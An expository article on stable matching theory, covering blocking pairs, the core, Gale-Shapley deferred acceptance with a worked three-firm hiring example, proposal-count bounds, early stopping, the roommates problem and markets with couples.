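# Stable matching without a central authority: why no pair wants to leave, and how proposals and rematching reach it

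## What makes a matching stable

Matching theory is the part of game theory that studies markets in which agents pair up and care whom they get. In hiring, for example, a worker cannot just take the job she likes best, because the firm has to want her too, and firms face the same limit. The theory goes back to a short paper by the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). *Bipartite choices* (LiCalzi 2022), a history of that paper, traces the problem to a 1960 magazine article about admissions at Yale University, where officers had to send out offers without knowing how many applicants would accept. Shapley shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics with Alvin Roth, who had found that the American market for new doctors used essentially the procedure from the 1962 paper.

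The paper's central idea is stability. A matching is stable when no agent would rather be alone than keep its partner, and no firm and worker would both prefer each other to what they have now. Under certain assumptions about how agents behave, such a matching lasts without anyone enforcing it, so stability matters in markets with no central authority.

### The model

A market consists of a set $F$ of firms and a set $W$ of workers. Each firm has one post and each worker can hold one job. Every agent ranks the agents on the other side and the option of staying alone from best to worst, without ties. Partners ranked below staying alone are unacceptable. Gale and Shapley, for instance, had colleges strike out any applicant they would refuse even if that left a place empty. Wages and other terms are not negotiable, so nobody can improve an offer with money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences'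 *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the scientific background to the prize, points out this restriction.

A matching is an assignment in which each agent has one partner or none, and partnership is mutual. In symbols it is a function $\mu$ from $F \cup W$ to itself. It sends each firm $f$ to a worker or to $f$ itself, and each worker $w$ to a firm or to $w$ itself, and $\mu(f) = w$ exactly when $\mu(w) = f$. An agent that $\mu$ sends to itself is alone, or "matched to yourself", as Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, puts it. Write $a \succ_i b$ for "agent $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$". Then:

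- $\mu$ is *individually rational* if no agent would rather be alone than with its partner, so that $i \succ_i \mu(i)$ holds for no agent $i$.
- A firm $f$ and a worker $w$ who are not partners form a *blocking pair* if both prefer each other to what they have: $w \succ_f \mu(f)$ and $f \succ_w \mu(w)$.
- $\mu$ is *stable* if it is individually rational and has no blocking pair.

One or both members of a blocking pair may be unmatched. For example, a firm with an empty post and a worker without a job block a matching if each finds the other acceptable.

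### A hiring example

Three firms, A, B and C, each want to hire one of three workers, x, y and z. Everyone prefers any partner to none, so every matching is individually rational, and only a firm-worker pair can make a matching unstable.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | z |
| B | x | y | z |
| C | y | x | z |
| x | B | C | A |
| y | A | C | B |
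| z | A | B | C |

The matching B-x, C-y, A-z gives B, C, x and z their first choices, but A gets the worker it likes least and y gets only her second choice. A ranks y above z, and y ranks A above C, so A and y are a blocking pair. Gale and Shapley describe how such a pair would act, using a college and an applicant as their example. The applicant tells the college that he would like to transfer, and the college admits him and drops someone else. Here A hires y and dismisses z, so C loses its worker and z loses her job, and neither can prevent it.

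Suppose that C and z, now both alone, pair up. The result is B-x, A-y, C-z. Nine firm-worker pairs are possible in this market and the matching contains three of them, which leaves six to check:

- A and x: A would gain, but x already has B, her first choice.
- A and z: z would gain, but A prefers y.
- B and y: both already have their first choices.
- B and z: z would gain, but B prefers x.
- C and x: C would gain, but x prefers B.
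- C and y: C would gain, but y prefers A.

In every case at least one of the two refuses, so the matching is stable. C and z each have their last choice, but everyone they would rather have prefers their current partner. Gale and Shapley's three-by-three example contains a more extreme case, a stable set of marriages in which every woman gets the man she ranks last.

### Why no pair leaves, and on what assumptions

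The definitions concern preferences only. To get from them to behaviour, one needs four premises:

1. Agents care only about their own partner.
2. Any firm and worker who both consent can pair, and any agent can leave its partner, without anyone else's consent.
3. A firm and a worker who would both gain can find each other and know that both gain.
4. Agents act on the immediate gain.

In a stable matching, no firm and worker will leave their partners for each other. Both would have to agree, and at least one of them would not get a better partner. That agent refuses because it cares only about its partner and does not look past the next step. No agent leaves to be alone either, because individual rationality means that each likes its partner at least as well as being unmatched. In an unstable matching, some agent would do better alone, or some firm and worker can find each other, see that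 both would gain, and pair up without anyone else's permission.

The claim that unstable matchings break up depends much more on the premises than the claim that stable matchings last. It fails if the two members of a blocking pair never meet, or if they meet but are not free to act. A stable matching can last even when agents know little about one another, because agents who cannot find each other cannot leave their partners for each other. Mistaken beliefs can still break it, since a worker may quit for an offer that never comes.

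Manea's (2016) lecture notes, *Matching Theory*, assume "no externalities", meaning that agents care only about their own partner. This rules out a firm that cares whom its rivals employ. Without this assumption, A might leave y where she is because it would hate to see C end up with z.

The rules of the market determine who is free to pair. Roth and Sotomayor (1990), in *Stable matchings*, give the example of a country where a young woman needed her father's consent to marry, so fathers would have to enter the model as players. In a labour market, the present employer could have the same power to block a match. If C could hold y to a long contract, A and y would still prefer each other to their current partners but could not pair, and the matching B-x, C-y, A-z would last even though it is unstable.

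The Royal Swedish Academy claims that outcomes are always stable only for an ideal market, where workers and firms have "unrestricted time and ability to make deals", and grants that real markets may differ from it in important ways. The premise that a pair can find each other excludes costly search and private preferences, because A must know that y exists and would come, as well as wanting her. The assumption that agents act on immediate gain rules out those who look ahead, such as a firm that turns down a better worker because it expects to lose her again.

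### Groups larger than a pair

The definition of stability considers only single agents and pairs, but larger groups, such as two firms and two workers, could also leave and rematch among themselves. The core is the set of matchings that no group can leave in this way with every member better off. Formally, a group $S$ can leave $\mu$ if there is a matching $\nu$ in which every member of $S$ is alone or has a partner from $S$, and $\nu(i) \succ_i \mu(i)$ for every $i$ in $S$. When each agent has at most one partner, the core is the same as the set of stable matchings.

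Suppose first that $\mu$ is not stable. Then some agent would rather be alone, or some pair blocks $\mu$. That agent or pair is a group that can leave, so $\mu$ is not in the core.

Now suppose that $\mu$ is not in the core, so some group $S$ can leave it for $\nu$, and each member $i$ of $S$ prefers $\nu$ to $\mu$. If $i$ is alone in $\nu$, then $i$ prefers being alone to $\mu(i)$, so $\mu$ is not individually rational. If $i$ has a partner $j$ in $\nu$, then $j$ also belongs to $S$, so $i$ and $j$ prefer each other to what they have in $\mu$ and are a blocking pair. In both cases $\mu$ is unstable.

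A larger group can do nothing that its pairs cannot, because its departure is just several separate departures at once. When rankings are strict, the result also covers groups in which some members gain and the others do not lose. A member who gains from a new partner changes that partner's match too, and without ties, a partner who does not lose from the change must gain. With ties this extension can fail, but *Core and stability notions in many-to-one matching markets with indifferences* (2022) proves that the basic equality, in which every member of the group must gain, still holds.

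The limit of one partner each matters more. In another chapter, *The structure of the set of stable matchings* (1990), Roth and Sotomayor warn that in more complex markets the stable matchings may be only part of the core. If agents on both sides can have several partners, a matching that no pair would upset may be outside the core.

### Stability and Nash equilibrium

The Royal Swedish Academy compares stability to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. Neither tends to change once reached. But in a matching market, Nash equilibrium is a far weaker condition, because an agent acting alone cannot form a pair. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, finds the same difficulty in trading partnerships and friendships, which generally need both sides to agree.

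A matching can be unstable even when no agent gains by acting alone. Suppose each agent in the hiring example writes down one name or none, and two agents pair if they name each other. Everyone names their partner in the unstable matching B-x, C-y, A-z. Firm A would rather have y, but if only A changes its note, y's note still names C and A ends up with nobody. Changing only y's note doesn't help either. The unstable matching is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is the outcome in which everyone hands in a blank note and nobody is matched.

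The same thing happens in a more realistic game, where agents report rankings to a central office that computes a stable matching for those rankings. Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings*, restate the known result that the Nash equilibria of this game produce exactly the matchings that are individually rational under the true preferences. Agents can obtain any such matching if each reports that only its partner in that matching is acceptable. Juarez, Manasero and Oviedo (2023), in *Nash implementation in a many-to-one matching market*, prove a version for firms that hire several workers. Bailey and Tovey regard many of these equilibria as unrealistic, since hardly anyone would claim to accept only the partner they like least. That seems right, and it is a reason to add conditions to Nash equilibrium. Stability adds one by allowing two agents to change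 their actions together.

### Efficiency and total welfare

A matching is Pareto efficient if no other matching makes some agent better off and none worse off. Every stable matching is Pareto efficient. If another matching made someone better off and no one worse off, that person would have a new partner. The new partner would also be better off, because preferences have no ties, so the two would have been a blocking pair in the original matching.

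An efficient matching need not be stable, as the hiring example shows. In the matching B-x, C-y, A-z, the agents B, C, x and z have their first choices, so any matching that leaves none of them worse off must keep all three pairs. The matching is therefore efficient, but A and y would still leave their partners for each other.

Efficiency here counts the preferences of both firms and workers. Roth gives an example, originally about men and women, of a stable matching with three firms in which two of them each hold the worker the other ranks first. If those two firms swapped workers, both would get their first choice, and the third firm would keep its worker. The stable matching is still efficient because the swap would leave both workers worse off.

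Nor does stability pick out the greatest total welfare. As a rough measure, add up the ranks that the six agents in the hiring example give their partners, so that a lower total is better. The stable matching scores 11. The unstable one scores 9, the best total of all six complete matchings. Ranks are a poor stand-in for welfare, since one agent's step from first to second choice may matter far more than another's, but better measures lead to the same conclusion. How large the loss can be depends on what one counts:

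- *Filled posts.* Gutin, Neary and Yeo (2025), in *Note on the size of a stable matching*, prove that a stable matching has at least half as many pairs as the largest individually rational one, and that it can have exactly half. In their smallest example one worker would take either of two firms and the other worker would take only the more popular firm. The popular firm and the flexible worker rank each other first, so they pair up. The other firm would hire nobody but the flexible worker, so it stays empty and the second worker stays unemployed, although a different matching would have filled both posts.
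- *Shared benefits.* In the model of *Stable Matching as Transport* (2024), where both partners get the same benefit from a match, any stable matching yields at least half of the greatest possible total. For every pair in the best matching, at least one member must already belong to an equally valuable pair in the stable one, or the two would block. Each stable pair can play this part for at most two others.
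- *Shared costs.* That guarantee does not carry over to costs. Emek, Langner and Wattenhofer (2011), in *The Price of Matching Selfish Vertices*, describe four agents whose best matching costs 2 in total. In the only stable matching, two of them choose each other and leave the remaining two to pair at a large cost.

### Stability and envy

Gale and Shapley looked for a way to assign applicants that was fair as well as durable. They wanted to avoid cases where an applicant prefers another college to his own and that college prefers him to someone it has admitted. Later writers call this justified envy, because the applicant envies another's place and the college ranks him above the person who holds it. In the matching B-x, C-y, A-z, worker y envies z's post at A, and the envy is justified because A ranks y above z. In the stable matching, z envies y's post at A, but that same ranking means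 her envy is not justified.

Absence of justified envy is a weaker property than stability. If nobody has a job, nobody can envy anyone else's, yet any firm and worker who accept each other would form a blocking pair. *Two-Sided Markets*, a textbook chapter by Echenique, Immorlica and Vazirani, distinguishes blocking pairs in which the firm's post is filled from those in which it is vacant. Only a filled post can give rise to envy. If a post is vacant and a worker acceptable to the firm would prefer it to her current situation, the matching has waste. A stable matching is individually rational and has neither justified envy nor waste.

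The distinction matters in practice when one side of the market does not choose. LiCalzi describes the placement of Turkish students in colleges, where exam scores set the order of applicants and the colleges have no say. The four premises do not apply there, because a college cannot make a private deal with an applicant it would like better. An unstable assignment would therefore not lead to defections, but an applicant who lost a place to someone with a lower score would still have a grievance.

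## How proposals in order of preference produce a stable matching

The definition of stability provides a way to check a matching, but not a way to find a stable one. Gale and Shapley provided a method for this, which they called deferred acceptance. One side of the market makes offers in order of preference, and each agent on the other side holds the best offer so far without committing until the end. People have independently discovered this procedure several times, and Roth suggests this is partly because it captures a "folk idea" of how markets operate.

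In what follows the firms propose. Workers could do so just as well, though which side proposes can affect who gets the better partners.

### The procedure

Each firm starts with a list of the workers it finds acceptable, from best to worst.

1. Each firm offers its post to the first worker on its list.
2. Each worker rejects every offer from a firm she finds unacceptable. She holds the best of the others and rejects the rest.
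3. Each firm that has just lost a worker or received a rejection makes an offer to the next worker on its list, if there is one.
4. Each worker compares any new offers with the one she holds, keeps the best acceptable one and rejects the rest.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no firm makes a new offer. Each worker then accepts the offer she holds, if she has one.

A firm makes no new offer while a worker holds its current one. In the hiring example the procedure takes four rounds and six offers:

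| Round | Offers | Answers | Held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to x, B to x, C to y | x holds B and rejects A; y holds C | B-x, C-y |
| 2 | A to y | y holds A and rejects C | B-x, A-y |
| 3 | C to x | x keeps B and rejects C | B-x, A-y |
| 4 | C to z | z holds C | B-x, A-y, C-z |

The result is the stable matching from the previous section. B made one offer, A two and C three, so B ended up with its first choice, A with its second and C with its third. In any market, the number of offers a firm makes is the rank it gives the worker it ends up with, because a firm reaches its fifth choice only after four rejections.

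### Why it stops

No firm makes an offer to the same worker twice, so the procedure must end. With $n$ firms and $n$ workers there can be at most $n^2$ offers, and a short argument improves on this when every agent finds every partner acceptable. A worker who has had an offer always holds one from then on, since she drops an offer only for a better one. Once all $n$ workers have had an offer, they therefore hold offers from all $n$ firms, and no firm is left to propose. So the last worker to hear from anyone gets exactly one offer. Each of the other $n-1$ workers gets at most $n$, and the total is at most

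$$n(n-1) + 1 = n^2 - n + 1.$$

Three firms and three workers need at most seven proposals, one more than in the example. In *Gale-Shapley Verified*, Nipkow credits the bound to the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Nipkow proves the bound, termination and stability, and the proof assistant Isabelle has checked the proofs.

Gale and Shapley's limit of $n^2 - 2n + 2$ is on the number of rounds. The first round has $n$ offers and every later round has at least one, so this limit agrees with the one on offers. Their paper includes a market with four agents on each side that takes the full ten rounds.

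The procedure still stops when the two sides differ in size or some agents find others unacceptable, but some firms may run out of workers to propose to, and some workers may never get an acceptable offer.

### Why the result is stable

The final matching is individually rational because no firm makes an offer to a worker it finds unacceptable, and no worker holds an offer from a firm they find unacceptable.

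Suppose firm $f$ prefers worker $w$ to what it ends up with. Since $f$ works down its list, it must have already made $w$ an offer, and she must have rejected it. Either she finds $f$ unacceptable, or she had a better offer. In the second case, her final offer is also better than $f$'s, because a worker only gives up an offer for a better one. Either way, $w$ does not prefer $f$ to what she ends up with, so they are not a blocking pair. The argument applies to every firm and worker, so no blocking pair exists. It also holds for any rankings, so every market of this kind has a stable matching.

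### Why acceptance has to wait

Suppose workers commit to the best offer they get in the first round. In the hiring example, x accepts B and y accepts C. Firm A, rejected by x, prefers y next, but y has already committed to C, so A hires z. The result is B-x, C-y, A-z, the unstable matching that A and y block.

Worker y accepted C's offer before her favourite firm, A, had made her one. A proposed to her a round later only because it had proposed to x first, and y could have predicted this only by knowing both A's ranking and x's. If she holds C's offer instead of accepting it, she does not need to predict A's offer. She loses nothing by waiting, and she can still switch to A when it proposes.

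The stability proof relies on the fact that, under deferred acceptance, a worker rejects a firm only if she has a better offer or does not want the firm at all. This no longer holds when workers commit at once, since y can turn A away merely because she has already signed with C. Early commitment does no harm if every firm has a different first choice that finds it acceptable, since each firm then gets the worker it wants most. But when two firms compete for one worker, the rejected firm reaches its next choice late, and that worker may already have committed to a firm she likes less.

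### Offers in any order

In the version above, all free firms make their offers at the same time. In 1971 McVitie and Wilson published a version in which firms make offers one at a time. As *Marriage Matching* (Knoblauch 2007) describes it, firms also enter the market one at a time. Each new firm proposes down its list, and if it displaces another firm, that firm proposes next. This continues until a worker gets her first offer, and then the next firm enters. The firms make exactly the same offers as in Gale and Shapley's version and end up with the same matching.

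Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, let students take turns applying in any order. They imagine students waiting in a hall and going one by one into a room to apply to universities. Rejected students go back to the hall, and anyone there may go next. The final assignment is the same whatever the order.

In the hiring example, let A enter first, then B, then C. A makes an offer to x, who holds it. B then makes an offer to x, who drops A, so A makes an offer to y, who holds it. When C makes an offer to y, she already holds A's offer and refuses C at once. x refuses C too, and C ends up with z. These are the same six offers as in the four-round version, although there y held C's offer for a time.

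To see why this always happens, suppose that two complete runs in the same market differ because some rejection occurs in run 1 but not in run 2. In the earliest such rejection in run 1, worker $w$ rejects firm $f$.

- By that point $f$ has received rejections from every worker it likes better than $w$. These came earlier, so they also occur in run 2, and $f$ makes $w$ an offer there too.
- If $w$ finds $f$ unacceptable, she rejects it in run 2 as well.
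- Otherwise she rejected $f$ for some firm $g$ that she likes better. Firm $g$ had also come down its list as far as $w$, after rejections that again occur in run 2. So $w$ gets offers from both firms in run 2 and cannot end up with $f$.

In each case $w$ rejects $f$ in run 2, which contradicts the assumption. The two runs therefore have the same rejections and offers, and end in the same matching.

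This result makes it much easier to do without a central authority. *Privacy Attacks on Stable Marriage* (2026) distinguishes a centralised version, in which an authority collects everyone's complete rankings and computes the matching, from a decentralised one, in which agents exchange offers in synchronised rounds. Since the order of proposals does not matter, agents do not need synchronised rounds either. A slow firm, or a worker who takes a week to compare two offers, delays the outcome but does not change it, and nobody has to decide whose turn it is.

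Agents on their own have trouble telling when the procedure is over, because each worker sees only the offers that reach her. If none comes for a month, the market may have settled, or a better firm may still be working down its list. A common closing date would tell everyone when to commit, but a date set too early would end the procedure before it finishes. Alternatively, workers could start work at the firm whose offer they hold and leave if a better one comes, so that nobody needs to know which offer is the last. *Statistics of stable marriages* describes the procedure in this form, with women who marry a proposer and divorce him for a better one.

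### What agents must know and what the rules must allow

A firm needs to know only its own ranking of the workers and the answers to its offers, not how other firms rank the workers, how the workers rank it, or which firms it is competing with. A worker needs even less information, because she compares only the firms that make her an offer. In the four-round run, x compares all three firms, y compares A with C, and z decides only whether C is better than no job.

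*Almost Stable Matchings in Constant Time* (Floréen, Kaski and colleagues, 2008) presents the procedure as a program for separate computers that can contact only their own acceptable partners. The computers need only four messages: "propose", "accept", "reject" and "break", which drops an offer held earlier. No message contains a ranking or mentions a third party.

The rules of the market matter more than the information:

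- *Offers stay open.* If C's offer to y ran out after the first round, y would have to choose between C and nothing before A came. Expiry dates, which are common in practice, thus bring back the problem of immediate acceptance.
- *Workers can drop a held offer without penalty.* If y had to compensate C for leaving, she might refuse A even though she prefers it.
- *Firms do not withdraw.* Suppose B took back its offer to x at the end. She has turned down A and C for B and now has nobody. Both firms would rather have her than the workers they hold, so each would form a blocking pair with her.
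- *Workers reject promptly.* A worker who holds two offers keeps one firm waiting that could be trying elsewhere. If she never lets it go, that firm may stay empty while a worker further down its list stays unemployed.

A firm with a single post must also make only one offer at a time. If it made offers to two workers at once, both could accept, and it would have to withdraw one.

### How many offers it takes

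The limit of $n^2 - n + 1$ proposals is the worst case. To model a typical case, theorists usually use a random market with $n$ agents on each side, in which every ranking is equally likely and independent of the others. Wilson (1972), in *An analysis of the stable marriage assignment algorithm*, found that the average number of proposals in such a market grows only like $n \log n$.

The reason is a classic puzzle about collecting coupons, which *The Short-Side Advantage in Random Matching Markets* (2019) uses for its proof. Imagine that firms forget who has rejected them and make each offer to a worker picked at random. Repeat offers achieve nothing, so forgetting can only add to the count. The run ends when every worker has had an offer. Once $i$ workers have had one, the chance that the next offer reaches a new worker is $(n-i)/n$, so on average it takes $n/(n-i)$ offers to reach her.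 Adding these up for $i = 0, 1, \dots, n-1$ gives an expected total of at most

$$n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right).$$

With 1,000 firms and 1,000 workers, this comes to about 7,485 offers, or seven or eight per firm, compared with a worst case of 999,001. Knoblauch reports that Knuth proved the true average is only slightly lower than this estimate, and that Boris Pittel later showed the actual number in large markets is very likely to be close to $n \ln n$.

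These figures depend on two assumptions that real markets seldom meet. The first is that firms disagree about who is good. Knoblauch proved that if the firms' rankings are random, the average number of offers still grows like $n \ln n$ whatever the workers' rankings are. But if all firms rank the workers identically, one firm gets its first choice, one its second and so on, which takes $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ offers, or 500,500 in the market of 1,000 a side. Real firms agree in part, so $n \ln n$ is probably too low for them.

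The other assumption is that the two sides are equal in number. *A Direct Proof of the Short-Side Advantage in Random Matching Markets* (2025) describes how, when proposers even slightly outnumber the other side, they end up on average with partners they rank around $n/\log n$ instead of around $\log n$. For 1,000 firms and 999 workers, a formula in *One Strategic Woman* (2026) gives roughly 144,000 offers, about nineteen times as many as with equal numbers. The run ends with equal numbers as soon as the last worker receives an offer, but with one extra firm, some firm always lacks a worker, so the run continues until one firm has been rejected by all 999. By then most workers hold good offers and reject nearly every new one.

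Making offers simultaneously helps less than one might expect. In *The Average Performance of a Parallel Stable Marriage Algorithm*, Tseng found that a method with many simultaneous proposals still needs on the order of $n$ rounds on average. In some rounds of deferred acceptance, only one firm is free to propose while everyone else waits.

### Stopping early

If the final part of the run is slow, agents may prefer to stop early and accept a few blocking pairs. By the reasoning in the stability proof, a firm whose offer a worker holds at that point is in no blocking pair, because every worker it prefers has already rejected it. Every remaining blocking pair therefore contains a firm with an empty post and a worker it has not yet made an offer to. In the terms of the previous section, stopping early can leave waste but no justified envy.

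In the hiring example, stopping after round 1 leaves A without a worker. Both y and z would accept A, so A forms a blocking pair with each of them. After round 2, the only blocking pair is C and z. Round 3 changes nothing, and round 4 removes that pair.

Floréen and colleagues proved a general guarantee based on this observation. Let $\Delta$ be the largest number of acceptable partners that any agent has. A firm is waiting if no worker holds its offer and it still has workers left to propose to.

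1. The number of waiting firms never rises, because a worker who takes on one firm displaces at most one other.
2. Every waiting firm received a rejection in the latest round. In Floréen and colleagues' count the first round contains only offers, so after $i$ rounds there have been at least $i-1$ rejections for every firm still waiting.
3. Only workers who hold offers have rejected anyone, and each has rejected at most $\Delta - 1$ firms. If $m$ workers hold offers, there have been at most $(\Delta-1)m$ rejections.
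4. So at most $(\Delta-1)m/(i-1)$ firms are waiting, and each belongs to at most $\Delta$ blocking pairs.

So after $1 + \Delta(\Delta-1)/\varepsilon$ rounds, there are at most $\varepsilon$ blocking pairs for every matched pair. This number of rounds does not depend on the size of the market. If nobody has more than five acceptable partners, 201 rounds leave at most one blocking pair for every ten matched pairs. That is far more rounds than most hiring seasons could hold, but the guarantee covers the worst possible rankings. Floréen and colleagues cite earlier computer experiments in which only a few blocking pairs were left long before the procedure finished.

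Stopping early also leaves some posts empty that a full run would have filled. *Local computation mechanism design* (2013) shows that if each of $n$ proposers lists at most $k$ names, stopping after $\ell$ rounds loses at most $nk/\ell$ matched pairs. For 1,000 firms with five names each, that is at most 100 pairs after 50 rounds.

Exact stability requires more communication than near stability. Floréen and colleagues give an example in which swapping two adjacent names in one agent's ranking replaces every pair in the only stable matching. To be certain of a stable matching, agents at one end of such a market need information from the other end, which can travel only one contact at a time. Nearly stable matchings are much less sensitive, since a change in one agent's ranking affects only agents within a fixed number of contacts.

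The guarantee weakens as lists grow longer. When everyone finds everyone acceptable, $\Delta$ equals $n$ and the formula gives no useful limit. *Fast distributed almost stable marriages* (Ostrovsky and Rosenbaum, 2014) and *A Few Shared Random Bits Suffice for Constant-Round Almost Stable Matching* (Chang and Chatterjee, 2026) avoid this problem by having firms propose to a whole block of their list at once, while workers consider all offers from the highest-ranked block of their own list that contains an offer. With these and other changes, the number of rounds in Chang and Chatterjee's method depends on neither the size of the market nor the length of the lists.

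Their result is of more theoretical than practical interest. It limits blocking pairs to a share of all acceptable pairs, so in a market of 1,000 a side where everyone is acceptable, an average of one per cent still allows 10,000 blocking pairs. The number of rounds is fixed but very large. For a share of ten per cent, the method as written takes more than 20 million rounds of proposals, while ordinary deferred acceptance would leave no blocking pairs in that market after fewer than a million. The method also requires some workers to refuse all further offers once they have a partner, even offers they would prefer. Computers in a network can follow that instruction, but a worker acting in her own interest would have no reason to.

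## When a stable matching exists and when it does not

Gale and Shapley's proof covers every possible set of rankings, but only in markets of the kind described so far. In those markets a firm can cross a worker off for good once she has turned it down. Three features of the market make this work:

- *There are two sides.* Firms only move down their lists and workers only move up theirs. No agent has to do both.
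- *Agents care only about their own partner.* Nothing that happens elsewhere in the market can make a worker regret turning a firm down.
- *Partners are not complements.* Two partners are complements if an agent wants one of them more when it also has the other. A firm with two posts might then lose interest in one worker because another has refused it.

Without one of these features a stable matching may still exist, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

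### One group instead of two

In the roommate problem there is a single group, and anyone can pair with anyone else. Gale and Shapley give an example with four people and no stable matching:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | d |
| b | c | a | d |
| c | a | b | d |
| d | any order | | |

There are three ways to divide the four into pairs:

- a-b and c-d: b prefers c to a, and c prefers b to d, so b and c block.
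- a-c and b-d: a prefers b to c, and b prefers a to d, so a and b block.
- a-d and b-c: c prefers a to b, and a prefers c to d, so a and c block.

Whoever has to live with d wants to leave, and one of the other two will always take them in. Leaving people unmatched does not help if everyone prefers any roommate to none, since any two unmatched people would pair up. Glitzner and Manlove (2025) point out in *Perspectives on Unsolvability in the Roommates Problem* that even three agents can have no stable matching. Without d, one of a, b and c is always alone and can break up the other two by pairing with one of them.

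In 1985 Robert Irving gave a two-phase method for deciding whether a roommate problem has a stable matching. The method takes time proportional to $n^2$ for $n$ agents, which disproved Knuth's conjecture that the problem was computationally intractable.

In the first phase, each agent proposes down its own list and holds the best proposal it receives. Because every agent both makes and receives proposals, b may hold a proposal from a while c holds one from b. Once an agent y holds a proposal from x, y strikes out everyone it ranks below x, and they strike out y. This rules out no stable matching, because x has proposed to the best agent left on its list, so x and y would block any matching that gave y someone worse than x. If any list becomes empty, there is no stable matching. If every list has exactly one name left, pairing each agent with that name gives the stable matching.

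Otherwise the second phase looks for a cycle of agents in which each one, by moving from the first to the second name left on its list, would displace the next. The method moves them all at once and strikes out more names. Repeating this leads either to one name on every list, which gives a stable matching, or to an empty list. Irving proved that these steps never remove the last stable matching, so an empty list means that none exists.

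The first phase is enough to show that the four roommates have no stable matching. Agent a proposes to b, b to c and c to a, and all three hold the proposals they get. Each of them ranks d below the proposer, so each strikes out d, which leaves d with no possible partner.

Jimmy Tan discovered in 1991 what causes the failure. He arranged agents in cycles, so that each agent has a successor and a predecessor. As Glitzner and Manlove define it, a *stable partition* is an arrangement in which

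1. every agent either prefers its successor to its predecessor or has the same agent as both, and
2. no two agents prefer each other to their predecessors.

A cycle of two is an ordinary pair, and a cycle of one is an agent alone. Tan proved that every roommate problem has a stable partition. Longer cycles can be broken into pairs without losing stability if they have an even number of agents, but not if they have an odd number. The same odd cycles appear in every stable partition, so a stable matching exists exactly when none of them has three or more agents. In the example, a, b and c form a cycle of three, and d is alone.

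This also explains why a two-sided market always has a stable matching. Every cycle in it alternates between firms and workers, so its length is always even.

A stable matching can exist even when some preferences run in a circle. Diamantoudi, Miyagawa and Xue (2002), in *Random Paths to Stability in the Roommate Problem*, give an example equivalent to changing the table so that a and d rank each other first. Those two then pair up, which leaves b and c to pair with each other. This matching is stable even though a, b and c still rank one another in a circle.

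A stable arrangement would always exist if people could share their time. Biró and Norman, in *Analysis of Stochastic Matching Markets*, describe Tan's result in terms of half-matchings, where an agent in an odd cycle spends half its time with each neighbour. Agents a, b and c would each live half the time with each of the other two. Agent a would like more time with b, but b would have to take that time from c, whom b prefers.

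Large roommate problems with random rankings usually have no stable matching. In simulations that Glitzner and Manlove cite, the share of problems with a stable matching fell from about 64 per cent for 100 agents to 33 per cent for 2,000. Chin and Michelen proved in *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution* (2026) that this share goes to zero as the number of agents grows, as Dan Gusfield and Irving had conjectured in 1989. The average number of stable matchings stays near $\sqrt{e}$, about 1.65, however many agents there are. But Chin and Michelen show that a large problem with at least one stable matching typically has many, so the average can stay this low only if most problems have none.

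The probability that a stable matching exists falls slowly as the market grows. Chin and Michelen's upper bound is $n^{-1/17}$, which is 44 per cent for a million agents, and a formula that Stephan Mertens fitted to simulations gives about 7 per cent. Even without a stable matching, most agents in such a market are unaffected. Glitzner and Manlove report a proof by Boris Pittel that the number of agents in odd cycles is likely to be at most of the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$, which is a smaller share of a larger market. In their own simulations, with up to 5,001 agents and several kinds of preferences, the odd cycles were few and short.

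### Couples who want jobs together

Complementarity can prevent a stable matching from existing even in a two-sided market. Suppose two workers are a couple and rank pairs of jobs together. A couple and two firms can then also block a matching, if the couple prefers the new pair of jobs and each firm wants the member it would get.

*Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) gives a small example. Firms G and H have one post each. Workers p and q are a couple and will accept posts only if p works at G and q works at H. Worker s is single and prefers G to H. Firm G prefers p to s, and H prefers s to q.

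- If the couple has both jobs, s is unemployed. H would rather have s than q, so s and H block.
- If s works at G, then H is empty. The couple blocks with both firms, since G prefers p to s and H prefers q to nobody.
- If s works at H or nowhere, G is empty, and s and G block.

No stable matching exists here, and deferred acceptance would cycle. When G rejects s in favour of p, s goes to H and displaces q. But p does not want to work at G without q and leaves, so G wants s back.

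The example needs only one couple, and *Matching with Couples Revisited* (Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim, 2010) shows that one couple can prevent a stable matching in a market of any size if there are not enough posts. It is also hard to tell whether a particular market has a stable matching. *Matching with Couples*, a survey by Biró and Klijn, reports a 1990 proof that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

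Restricting couples' preferences can guarantee that a stable matching exists. A couple's preferences are *responsive* if the couple is better off whenever one partner gets a job he or she likes better and the other's job stays the same. Klaus and Klijn (2005) explain in *Paths to Stability for Matching Markets with Couples* that if preferences are responsive and each firm has one post, existence follows from the ordinary theorem. One can work out a separate ranking for each partner and treat them as single workers, and any matching that is stable for the singles is also stable for the couples. When firms have more than one post, a stable matching may not exist even if preferences are responsive, as *Stability in Many-to-One Matching with Couples having Responsive Preferences* (2025) shows by example.

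Real couples rarely have such preferences, because they want to live in the same place. A better job for one of them in another city may make the couple worse off. Kojima and colleagues studied nine years of rankings from the American market for psychology internships. Only 1 of the 167 couples met a slightly weaker version of the condition, which covers only acceptable jobs, but they still found a stable matching for each year.

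Couples are less likely to prevent a stable matching in a large market. When a couple displaces a worker who isn't part of a couple, she applies to the next firm on her list and may displace someone else, who then applies elsewhere. The chain ends when someone reaches a vacant post. It can prevent a stable matching only if it reaches a firm where a member of a couple has applied, which is unlikely in a large market with few couples and many vacancies. Kojima and colleagues prove that the probability of a stable matching approaches one as the market grows, provided that applicants' lists stay short and the number of couples grows slowly enough.

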